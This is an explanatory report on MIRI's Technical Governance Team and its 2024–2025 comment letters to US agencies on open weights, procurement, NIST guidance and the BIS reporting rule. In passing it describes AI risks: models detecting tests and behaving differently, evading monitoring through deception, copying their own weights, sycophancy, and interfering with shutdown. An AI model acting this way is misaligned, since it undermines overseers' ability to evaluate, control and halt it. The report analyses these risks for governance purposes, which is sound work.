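# MIRI's Technical Governance Team and its responses to government consultations, 2024–2025

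## The team, its aims and how government consultations work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. In early 2024 it set up a Technical Governance Team to work on the technical side of AI regulation. One of the team's stated jobs was to respond when governments asked the public for advice. Between March 2024 and March 2025, MIRI sent at least seven such responses, all to recipients in the United States.

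### From alignment research to policy

For most of its history MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's objectives and behaviour to match what its developers or users intend. A system that departs from those intentions is misaligned. In an update at the end of 2024, MIRI said it had pulled back from this work in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public communication and governance in 2023, because alignment research, both its own and the whole field's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI now says that unless governments act together to suspend research on the most advanced AI, an "extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely".

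Harlan Stewart, who restarted MIRI's newsletter in April 2024, described two changes of mind behind the new strategy. Staff had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. The case for switching can hold even if such an agreement is unlikely, as long as it is a better bet than solving alignment in time. Readers who are more optimistic about alignment research have much less reason to accept that case.

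Malo Bourgon, previously MIRI's chief operating officer, became chief executive as the strategy changed. In December 2023 he was one of sixteen guests at a Senate forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". When his *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader welcomed the pivot but wondered whether people MIRI had recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could do policy work.

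A member of MIRI's communications staff wrote, in reply to a forum post by the user Roko, that MIRI's work in Washington was limited by its status as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. That status restricts lobbying on legislation. The restriction doesn't cover comments to executive agencies on their own rules and guidance, so a charity can send as many of these as it likes.

### The team and its remit

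Lisa Thiergart, who had joined MIRI as research manager in the summer of 2023, founded the team in February 2024, according to MIRI's staff page, which now lists her as a former research lead. Stewart's newsletter made the team public in April. The team then consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, a physicist by training who had joined MIRI in December 2022 to do technical alignment work. It hoped to reach five to eight people by the end of the year. Aaron Scher joined in July.

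Stewart announced that the team would look for weaknesses in Responsible Scaling Policies, the rules by which some AI companies tie their safety measures to how capable their models become, and work on amendments and alternatives. The team would also advise policymakers and respond to requests for comments from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the EU and the UN.

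The team's longer-term aims, listed on MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page, are international coordination, better security at AI developers, better regulation, and making sure that dangerous AI development could be shut down if there were broad international agreement to do so. A year later, the shutdown aim became central to the research agenda in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025).

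MIRI wants frontier research suspended, but it also spends time on federal purchasing rules. It explained why it takes part in consultations in its first letter, to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. MIRI (2024) conceded that current AI systems were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and said that it mainly wanted to help set "a good precedent for future systems". On this view, a rule for today's fairly harmless models is worth arguing over because it may still be in force, or serve as the template, when models are dangerous. It is unclear whether agencies write rules that way.

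The letters also made up a fair share of the team's publications in its first year. A reader of the end-of-year update on the forum LessWrong could find only two papers by the team. A member of MIRI's communications staff replied that there was more, but that public output for the year had been "quite small".

### Executive Order 14110 and the submissions

Most of the requests that the team answered in 2024 stem from Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial ...", which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and this one gave them a long list of tasks. NTIA had to consult the public about powerful models that anyone can download. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend and manage, asked for views on how the government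 should buy AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, drafted a rule requiring companies to report on their largest models and computing clusters, which are large sets of linked chips that can work together to train or run AI.

The order's key term was "dual-use foundation model". BIS repeated the definition in the Federal Register notice of its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across many contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control "through means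 of deception or obfuscation". The second example is close to the danger that worries MIRI most, and it was in the president's order before the team existed.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Unfinished agency work under the order lost its mandate, so if a recommendation was not adopted, the agency may have rejected it on its merits or the revocation may have come before the agency finished its work.

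These are the submissions known from 2024 and 2025. Others may exist, though none to the EU or the UN has come to light.

| Date | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2024 | NTIA | Models with widely available weights |
| 29 April 2024 | OMB | Federal purchasing of AI |
| 17 May 2024 | Office of Senator Mitt Romney | Framework on extreme AI risks by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King |
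| 1 June 2024 | NIST | Draft profile on generative AI (NIST AI 600-1) |
| 9 September 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST | Draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models (NIST AI 800-1) |
| 11 October 2024 | BIS | Proposed reporting rule for AI models and computing clusters |
| March 2025 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | AI Action Plan |

MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) is unsigned and carries MIRI's name, but it lists no author or contact and doesn't mention the team. The other five letters of 2024 all give Thiergart and Barnett as points of contact. Although the drafter is unknown, it still seems fair to count the letter as the team's, because the team was a month old by then and its website lists the letter among its work.

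### Compute, weights and evaluations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is a level above which a rule applies. Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models and a separate one for clusters, at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model to the 10^26 threshold. In practice it would take longer, because real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum.

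Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA-1 leaked in 2023. After that, anyone with a copy and suitable hardware could use the model without Meta's permission or knowledge, and Meta had no way to recall the copies.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with a task that stands in for a dangerous activity. In its letter to OMB, MIRI (2024) gave the example of a programming test. If a model does badly on it, the testers may infer that the model could not help with a cyberattack either. That inference can be wrong if the test measures the wrong skill or if the testers did not get the model's best performance. Trying to get a model's best performance is called capability elicitation, and in its comments on NIST's generative AI profile, MIRI (2024) listed methods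 such as better prompts, further training and access to tools.

### What governments owe to those who comment

A request for information (RFI) openly invites views before a government has drafted anything. OMB's consultation on purchasing and the White House's call on the AI Action Plan were both RFIs. The government has no duty to reply to the comments it receives. OMB's *Request for Information* (2024) made comments voluntary and said only that they "may be used to inform sound decision-making". The NTIA consultation was formally a request for comment, since it posed a list of published questions, but commenters were in much the same position. NTIA committed to using the responses for a report to the president, but not to answering them.

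NIST's two consultations concerned drafts of voluntary guidance, so commenters could at least propose changes to specific sentences. US law doesn't require an agency to respond to comments on such guidance, and there can be many of them. NIST's page for the generative AI profile lists about 80, including submissions from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A proposed rule is different, because the final version will bind people. Ordinarily the Administrative Procedure Act governs the process, and courts expect the agency to answer significant comments when it issues the final rule. The BIS reporting rule was subject to a different procedure because BIS based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president, among other things, demand information from industry for national defence. Section 4559 of GovInfo's *Title 50*, the part of the US Code on war and national defence,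 exempts regulations under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act but imposes many of the same requirements. The agency must publish the regulation in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for comment, consider every comment it receives and include written responses in the final regulation.

BIS published its proposal on 11 September 2024 and accepted comments for thirty days, until 11 October. Because BIS was proposing a regulation, MIRI's letter was the only one of the seven that came with a legal right to an answer. However, an agency has to answer comments only if it issues a final regulation.

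Appointed chairs wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in successive drafts, taking feedback between them. The code is voluntary and tells providers of such models how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The third draft, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes hundreds of participants from industry, academia and civil society and three rounds of feedback. Participants gave much of this feedback through online surveys. The form completed by the trade association ACT (2024) has a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5 for the first draft as a whole and a comment box limited to 2,000 characters. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) has further boxes of the same size for additional measures, and a list of topics on which respondents could ask for more detail. The article of the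 AI Act that provides for such codes does not require replies to individual comments.

Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* explains that Romney and three colleagues set out their framework in a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. MIRI wrote to Romney's office with suggestions, but the framework was not a government consultation in any of the senses above, and no set procedure applied.

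### What would count as influence

If a submission requests something that appears in the final text, that alone is weak evidence that the submission influenced it, because the request may already have been in the draft. For example, MIRI told OMB to treat systems trained with more than 10^26 operations as potentially dangerous, but that figure came directly from Executive Order 14110, so its appearance in a later federal document would not be evidence of MIRI's influence. For a match to count as evidence, the request should be missing from the draft and present in the final version.

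It should also be a request that few others made. Many organisations with similar worries wrote to the same agencies. Apollo Research, METR, Control AI, Conjecture and the Future of Life Institute appear with MIRI on NIST's list for the generative AI profile. On the reporting rule, MIRI asked BIS to require prompt notice of significant unexpected developments between the regular quarterly reports. Palisade Research, another AI safety group, asked for much the same thing, with a deadline of five days. If BIS had adopted the idea, nobody outside the agency could have known which letter had persuaded it.

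The test is harder to apply to an RFI, because there is no draft to compare with the final policy. The only available check is whether the policy contains something distinctive that the government had shown no sign of wanting before.

An official's acknowledgement that a particular comment led to a particular change would be better evidence of influence than any textual match. The written responses in a final Defense Production Act rule might provide this, but a general thank-you to everyone who wrote in does not. A letter may have had an effect even without such evidence. For example, it may have helped keep a good provision in a draft when others wanted it removed, which would not show in the text.

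## March to September 2024: open model weights, federal purchasing and NIST guidance

Between March and September 2024, MIRI wrote to NTIA, OMB and Senator Romney's office, and twice to NIST. The five letters covered subjects from downloadable models to government contracts, but all rest on the same argument about testing. A capability evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't reliably show that the model lacks one.

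### What a failed test can prove

In its letter to NTIA, MIRI listed three questions that a developer should be able to answer "with scientific rigor" before calling a system safe: whether testers have drawn out everything the model can do, whether the stand-in tasks they use measure the ability that matters, and whether the list of dangerous capabilities covers every way the model could do unacceptable harm. MIRI saw a good deal of guesswork in companies' answers.

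Tests can miss a model's dangers in several ways. Developers have found, long after training, that new prompting methods or further training made a model more capable than anyone had thought. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and MIRI cited Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as an early example of a model noticing a test. *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024), MIRI's September letter to NIST's AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that can't exploit one class of software flaw but could exploit another if an attacker gave it the right documentation. Testers also don't look for harms that nobody has thought of.

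Suppose, to use invented numbers, that testers start with a 20% suspicion that a model could help someone make a weapon, and that their tests would miss this ability 30% of the time. If the model fails every test, the suspicion falls to (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%. With a miss rate of 5%, it would fall to about 1%. A failed test is therefore evidence that the model lacks the ability, and may be strong evidence, but nobody knows the miss rate, and it may well rise as models get better at recognising tests.

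MIRI concluded that doubt should make developers more careful: "We should not assume that uncertainty makes things safer." This conclusion also depends on the premise that wrongly releasing a dangerous model is much worse than wrongly holding back a safe one. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, or who expects large benefits from early release, can accept everything MIRI wrote about testing and still want the model released.

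*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the U.S. AI Safety Institute guidance that MIRI was commenting on, suggests starting with tasks that are easier than the dangerous one. A model that can't find an obvious flaw in a few lines of code is unlikely to break into a well-defended network. This partly solves the problem with proxy tasks, but it doesn't help if the testers failed to get the model's best performance or never listed the relevant harm. It also stops working once models pass the easy tests, and testers then need harder and more expensive ones.

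### Open weights and federal purchasing

The argument is strongest when a mistake can't be undone, as with the release of model weights. A company that offers a model through its own servers can restrict it or switch it off. Once the weights are public, as with LLaMA-1, users can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and someone may later discover an ability that the original testers missed. MIRI therefore asked NTIA to set the precedent that developers release weights only when they can be confident that no significant harm will follow.

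MIRI acknowledged that open weights let outside researchers study how models work and how to make them safer, and counted this as a reason to make current models more open. For stronger models, it suggested that the government pay for controlled access to their internals, for instance through the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that provides researchers with computing power.

A rule of this kind is weak if it binds only careful developers. MIRI estimated, "at least naively", that open models trailed closed ones by about two years, and that weights comparable to the closed systems of early 2024 might be public by early 2026. But in July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it presented as a rival to the best closed models. MIRI answered that government should prevent harmful releases, but a US rule wouldn't bind a developer abroad.

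NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, came out a week after Meta's release. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions but didn't rule them out for the future, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. MIRI largely agreed about the models of the day, which it thought were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. But it wanted evidence that a model was safe before its release, whereas NTIA wanted evidence of danger before restricting one.

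MIRI's *OMB Procurement of Artificial Intelligence RFI* (2024) applies the same burden of proof to federal purchasing. For powerful models, which MIRI provisionally defined by the order's compute threshold, a vendor would have to explain:

- how the system could cause harm in the setting where the agency will use it, and why the list is complete;
- which tests measure the dangerous capabilities, and why those tests are the right ones;
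- how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and why they believe they reached the maximum.

If the vendor couldn't give adequate answers, the agency shouldn't buy. MIRI warned against treating this as a "box-checking exercise", and wanted the agency and the vendor each to assess the risks independently. The vendor knows more about the system, but the agency has a stronger incentive to look for problems. If the vendor's assessment was much laxer than the agency's, the agency would have a strong reason to choose another vendor. An agency would probably struggle to assess the risks independently in practice, because much of its information would come from the vendor and few agencies employ people who can test a frontier model.

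OMB issued its purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, in autumn 2024. The memorandum based its extra requirements on use, applying them when an AI system affected people's rights or safety, and did not cover national security systems. MIRI had wanted the requirements to depend on how powerful the model was, and had asked OMB to include national security systems and the intelligence agencies. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-22, which put more weight on competition between vendors and on buying American AI. The new memorandum still based requirements on use, under the new label "high-impact AI".

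### Models that act on their own

The senators' framework dealt with people who misuse AI, for example to build biological weapons. MIRI's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) mainly asks the senators to add risks from "model autonomy", meaning harm that arises from the model's own behaviour even when the user is well-intentioned and well-informed. For example, a model might launch a cyberattack to obtain resources or copy its own weights to a less secure place.

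People can misuse a model only once they have access to it, but a model that acts on its own could do harm during training or in-house testing. MIRI therefore wanted evaluations during development as well as before release. It expected tests for autonomy to be harder than tests for misuse, because testers need to know everything the model could do, not just what a person could get it to do. MIRI also asked the senators to require outside audits of both safety and security, so that AI companies would not be "grading their own homework".

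In December 2024, Romney and several colleagues turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill still centred on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in early January.

MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) raised the same concern with NIST, which was drafting a profile of the risks of generative AI. NIST's April draft mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under the heading "Human-AI Configuration", alongside problems such as people trusting a chatbot too much. MIRI wanted a separate category for misalignment, arguing that it needs its own tests and precautions and can arise without any human interacting with the system. A warning label that might help an overly trusting user, for example, would not stop a model from evading its developer's monitoring.

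NIST's final profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), came out in July and listed twelve risks. "Human-AI Configuration" now covered over-reliance, automation bias, aversion to algorithms, emotional entanglement and treating software as a person, almost exactly what MIRI had proposed to leave there. NIST had removed the term "misalignment" from that heading, where MIRI thought it didn't belong, but had not added a separate category for it. For MIRI's purposes, this arguably made the final profile worse than the draft.

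NIST said it had concentrated on risks that already had evidence behind them and had not considered "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. It added that its public working group had covered only governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. MIRI had made it easier for NIST to exclude the speculative risks by conceding that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment serious. But MIRI had also given an example from existing models, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what it expects they want to hear. NIST could have listed sycophancy under its own standard of evidence.

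NIST also left poorly evidenced risks for future revisions, whereas MIRI had asked it not to let organisations assume that a risk is small because it is hard to measure.

### A threshold that nobody can check

By September MIRI was asking for numerical risk thresholds. The first draft of the AI Safety Institute's misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1, advised each developer to decide what level of risk it considered unacceptable. MIRI said developers shouldn't set these thresholds alone. It argued that independent experts and the public should at least be able to criticise them, and that ideally a qualified third party would set or approve them. As an example, it suggested that a developer promise not to deploy a model in a way that carries more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing more than 1,000 deaths.

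At the limit, a 1/1000 chance of killing at least 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is at least one. The sample rule sets no maximum death toll, so a 1/1000 chance of killing a billion people, with a million expected deaths, would also be within the limit. To cover the disasters that worry MIRI most, the rule would need lower limits for larger death tolls, such as one in a million for a million deaths. The limit also applies to each deployment separately. If companies made 100 independent deployments, each exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

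Checking whether a model meets the limit is harder still. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is below 1/1000, a regulator would need about 3,000 comparable deployments without a disaster, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by testing parts separately and combining the failure rates, but there is no accepted way to do that for the behaviour of a large neural network. When it proposed the threshold, MIRI admitted that there are "not currently good methods" for determining whether a model has crossed one. It also worried that developers would use "unprincipled arguments" to show that they were complying.

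For the most severe risks, MIRI therefore wanted developers to make an affirmative safety case, a documented argument with evidence that a system is safe, and have independent assessors judge it before they could continue. In June, MIRI had asked for something similar for any system found capable of large-scale harm, and wrote that the case should "guarantee" that the system will not cause harm. That is a very high standard, since a safety case in other industries is usually an argument that a risk is acceptably low.

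Under a numerical limit, a developer with poor measurements can claim to be below the limit, but if it has to make a safety case, it must wait until it has better evidence. If MIRI is right about evaluations, no developer could currently make a good case for a sufficiently powerful model, so the requirement would work as a halt. MIRI came close to saying this in its letter to OMB, where it wrote that its questions might be impossible to answer and that using such systems might then not be responsible.

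The red lines that MIRI proposed in September are easier to apply. They are firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if a model reaches a set level on specific capability tests. Evaluations suit this purpose because a model that passes a test for a dangerous capability has shown that it has it. Red lines still fail if testers miss a capability, so MIRI also asked for protocols for quickly withdrawing a model that turned out to be unacceptably dangerous. For powerful models, it preferred access through the developer's servers to the release of weights, because a developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are released.

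### Two drafts of NIST AI 800-1

The institute published a second draft, also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. Both drafts are public, so readers can compare them to see whether the institute acted on MIRI's requests.

| MIRI's request | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Less optimistic language | Methods for evaluating safeguards "nascent" | Approaches to managing misuse risk in general "still nascent"; some objectives perhaps out of reach for now |
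| A warning that easy tests can miss dangers | Only the opposite case: easy tests that exaggerate a danger | The same one-sided example |
| Outside review of risk thresholds | Thresholds set by the developer | No thresholds in the main text; the developer's own "risk tolerance" still there |
| Red lines for halting development | As a last resort, "not develop the model at all" | As a last resort, "delaying the development of the model" |
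| Protocols for withdrawing a model | Withdrawal as an option for "significant misuse risk" | Withdrawal as an option for "sufficiently extreme misuse risk" |
| Access through servers rather than open weights | Advice to consider when open weights are appropriate | Advice to consider a period of server access before releasing weights |

The revised draft moved away from MIRI's position on halting and withdrawal. The institute also removed cancellation from the options for a deployment whose risks a developer can't manage, leaving only changes and delay. Both drafts advise developers to adjust or halt development while the risk of theft is too high, but that advice predates MIRI's response.

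The advice on server access is the closest match with something MIRI wanted, but it is weak evidence of influence because the first draft already included the idea of starting with a limited audience and widening access gradually. The more modest language has another possible source. *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), from SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 information and software companies, has the same date as MIRI's letter. SIIA wanted the institute to recognise the limits of measuring misuse risk and to label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. MIRI and SIIA agreed that the draft promised more than anyone could deliver. MIRI thought that developers of powerful models should hold back until the science improved, while SIIA's label would have made the guidance less demanding. The institute could partly satisfy both by admitting that the methods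 were immature.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts and lists the main changes. These include more detail on evaluations, new appendices on biological, chemical and cyber risks, more attention to open models, and an emphasis on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. None of MIRI's main requests is on the list. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". This is the group's own account, but at least the changes on open models fit its interests.

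Other groups concerned with AI risk also replied. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, submitted the *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford, responded to the misuse guidance with *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in which Schuett, Williams and colleagues noted that GovAI had also commented on the generative AI profile. The institute's July draft already cited GovAI's research on information sharing and on outside researchers' access to models, so the drafters knew of its work before the consultation opened.

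The second draft appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The institute had also based it on the National AI Initiative Act and a national security memorandum of October 2024, so the draft kept part of its legal basis. When NIST updated its announcement on 4 February, it was still inviting comments until 15 March. In *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, an article updated in March 2026, Werner (2024) described the guide as an active initiative as of August 2025, but still a draft.

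## October 2024: the proposed US reporting rule for AI models and computing clusters

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent AI companies a compulsory survey about their largest models. In September it proposed a rule that would have required such reports regularly. MIRI welcomed the proposal in an eleven-page response, made up mostly of questions it wanted BIS to ask companies. Several were about whether a company could shut down its computing clusters or stop its research in an emergency.

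### What companies would have had to report

Under the procedure in BIS's Federal Register (2024) notice, a company would have had to email the agency every quarter if it was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- training a model in a run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, whose machines are linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

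BIS would then send the company questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions had to cover four topics:

- training activities and plans, including the protection of training runs against sabotage or intrusion;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how they protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response;
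- other information about safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The agency justified the requirement on grounds of defence. It wanted to know whether American companies were building models that the defence industry could use, and whether those models were reliable and secure. MIRI wanted the same information so that the government could prepare for rapid advances in AI and, if necessary, "prevent or halt dangerous AI development".

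### Training runs between two reports

A cluster exactly at the threshold would need about 11.6 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, or 29 days at a more realistic 40%. A company could therefore decide on a large run just after its April report, finish it in May and be using the model before its July report was due. The duty to report plans six months ahead would not cover this run, because the company would have had no such plan in April.

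In MIRI's *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), the team accepted quarterly reports but asked BIS to also require prompt notice of important changes. A company that unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold would have to tell BIS within a short period, such as one business week. MIRI thought this would also remove an incentive to start risky runs right after filing a report.

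MIRI also wanted the interval between reports to follow the typical length of large training runs, so that companies would report more often if runs became shorter. The team thought run length might stop being a good guide to reporting frequency once AI did much of the research, or once models improved mainly by computing for longer when answering questions. It also wanted BIS to track how accurately companies predicted their own plans.

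Anthropic asked for the opposite. In a review of the comments, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reported that the company wanted to file reports only twice a year and have more time to answer questions. The two requests could be reconciled. If companies had to give prompt notice of anything unplanned, the routine reports would matter less, and BIS could have required them less often without losing much.

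The cluster threshold would also have missed some clusters that could train a reportable model within months. Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) suggested in a footnote that 10^19 operations per second might be a better figure, because a cluster of that size could train a 10^26-operation model in roughly a quarter of a year (about 116 days at full use). The developer would have to report such a run anyway, but a report from the cluster's owner would give BIS a way to detect a developer who didn't.

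### Three tiers of secrecy

BIS asked how it should store the answers, which would include some of the companies' most valuable secrets. MIRI proposed three tiers. The top tier would hold "algorithmic secrets", such as a method that lets models learn much faster, along with the location of model weights and cybersecurity details. BIS could share material in the middle tier, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, with selected agencies and trusted partners. The lowest tier would hold general information that would do little harm if it became public.

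The lowest tier is hard to reconcile with the Defense Production Act, the law behind the rule. BIS had promised in the Federal Register notice to treat everything it received as confidential under the Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defence. MIRI didn't explain how BIS could publish even harmless answers under that restriction.

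Under the proposed rule, companies would send their notifications to an ordinary government email address. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked BIS in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) to publish an encryption key for that address, so that nobody could read the messages in transit.

### Should the compute threshold fall?

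MIRI argued that a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. It said the compute needed halves about every 8 months. At that rate, a threshold that began at 10^26 would have to be 10^26 × 2^(−t/8) after t months to catch the same level of capability. After two years, or three halvings, it would have to be 10^26 / 8, or 1.25 × 10^25.

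It is unclear how well the 8-month estimate has held up. Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from training models to reason and letting them compute for longer before they answer, and a halving rate for training compute captures only part of that. After two years, the threshold would be 6.25 × 10^24 with a halving every 6 months, but four times as high, 2.5 × 10^25, with a halving every 12 months.

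BIS seems to have had raising the thresholds in mind instead. It expected more companies to cross them as the industry grew, and noted in the Federal Register that updating the thresholds "may limit the number of additional impacted entities". Raising them makes sense if the government wants to follow the few most advanced developers. But if some level of capability is dangerous in itself, it makes sense to lower them, because reaching that level takes less computation every year. Even on MIRI's view, though, BIS wouldn't need to keep tracking every model that matched the best of 2024 if those models had turned out to be harmless.

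The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, thought BIS should base its thresholds on performance and not use compute at all. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, it argued that a model trained with a lot of compute may be harmless while a smaller, better one is dangerous. It also pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, in the same department as BIS, already assessed risk by capability.

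MIRI agreed with most of the premises. It listed fine-tuning, better prompting, outside tools and longer computation at the time of use (as in OpenAI's o1) as ways to make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute. It still called compute the best measure "currently available" and wanted BIS to use it until there was a better one.

MIRI could have made a stronger reply. The rule was meant to give the government notice of training runs before they happened, when a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but can't yet test the model's performance. Performance tests could have supplemented the compute threshold after training, but they would have been a poor replacement because they easily miss dangerous abilities.

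The Center for Data Innovation also objected that the rule would burden open-source projects. Many people may contribute to such a project informally and from several countries, so it can be hard to say who "owns" or "possesses" the model. This worry was mostly theoretical at the threshold of 10^26 operations, since only large companies could pay for a training run that size. It would become more serious if BIS lowered the threshold as MIRI wanted.

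### Chips, power and customers

All four of BIS's topics concern models, but a company that only rents out computing power would also have had to report its clusters. MIRI therefore asked for a fifth topic covering the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. Operators would report the number and type of their chips, the connections between them, their power use, planned expansions and long-term electricity contracts. They would also report what hardware they had sold or disposed of in the past six months, and who received it.

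MIRI wanted operators to give BIS information about customers who bought large amounts of compute, including some below the reporting threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could divide a training run among several providers, so that each saw only a modest order. BIS might notice the pattern if it could see all the orders.

MIRI asked that operators report how much of each cluster's work was training, how much was running finished models and how much was unrelated to AI. It acknowledged that operators would need to know how customers used the machines. This would require providers to look more closely at their customers' activity, even though some customers rent computing power on the understanding that the provider won't look at what they run.

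MIRI's approach relied on companies to report accurately, while the Future of Life Institute proposed more ways to check their reports. It called for a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, with BIS able to compare reports from chip makers, cloud providers and developers. Within a year, chip sellers would also have to verify chips' locations by measuring how long a signal takes to travel to a chip and back. The institute also wanted a confidential channel for employees to tell BIS if their company's report was misleading. Such checks are more useful than additional reporting questions if a developer has a reason to hide a training run.

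### AI that speeds up AI research

MIRI asked BIS to collect information on how developers were using their own models to accelerate AI research, and on new training methods, unpublished breakthroughs and the companies' internal forecasts of future capabilities. It argued that important advances might increasingly happen inside companies without the public hearing of them. A model can speed up its developer's research for months before anyone outside the company can use it, and rules that apply only at release would not cover that period.

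METR suggested some ways to measure this. Companies could report their models' scores on a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and survey their employees on how much they expected progress to speed up over the next year. A staff survey is easy to run, but the answers may reflect the mood at the company as much as the models.

METR's other proposed changes were mostly corrections to the text. Executive Order 14110 had named dangerous abilities that red-team reports should cover, such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but BIS had left them out of the binding part of the rule. METR asked BIS to include them there. BIS also wanted to hear about measures "to improve performance" on red-team tests. METR proposed replacing "performance" with "safety", because a model that performs better on a test of whether it can help build a biological weapon is more dangerous.

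### Who can switch it off?

MIRI's most distinctive questions were about halting capacity, its later term for the technical, legal and organisational ability to stop a dangerous AI system or AI development. MIRI wanted cluster operators to describe where someone could shut the cluster down, each step of a complete shutdown, and who had the authority to order one. It wanted developers to explain how and by what criteria they would decide to stop a dangerous project, and how they would notify the authorities. Developers would also report whether they had rehearsed any of this, how often, and what they had learned. OpenAI had already promised in its Preparedness Framework to hold safety drills at least once a year.

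MIRI cited a fire at a data centre in France as evidence that nobody should assume a quick shutdown is possible. Cutting the electricity took three hours because the site had no universal cut-off.

The case for asking about this is good, but the fire is an imperfect comparison. An operator can normally stop a training run by giving the computers a command. A physical cut-off matters when that fails, for example because an attacker has taken control of the system or the model itself interferes with the command. Cutting the power to one site also doesn't affect copies of the weights elsewhere, so BIS would have needed the answers about weights and security as well.

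A company could have complied by answering these questions, even if it had no shutdown plan and had never held a drill. MIRI hoped that having to answer would encourage companies to make plans. This seems plausible, since few executives would want to tell a national security agency every quarter that they had none. Governments that one day agreed to halt AI development would also need to know in advance where the clusters were and how to turn them off.

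Neither METR nor the Future of Life Institute asked BIS to collect this information. The Future of Life Institute did point out that chips could be built to run only with revocable permission. Such chips would be more powerful than a written plan, but also much more controversial.

### How much should BIS be able to ask?

Many of MIRI's questions went beyond the four topics in the rule. For example, MIRI wanted companies to give details of employees who had recently left, especially those who had known sensitive information. BIS had left room for such questions by stating that its own "may not be limited to" the listed topics. Bullock thought that this gave the agency extremely broad powers to gather information.

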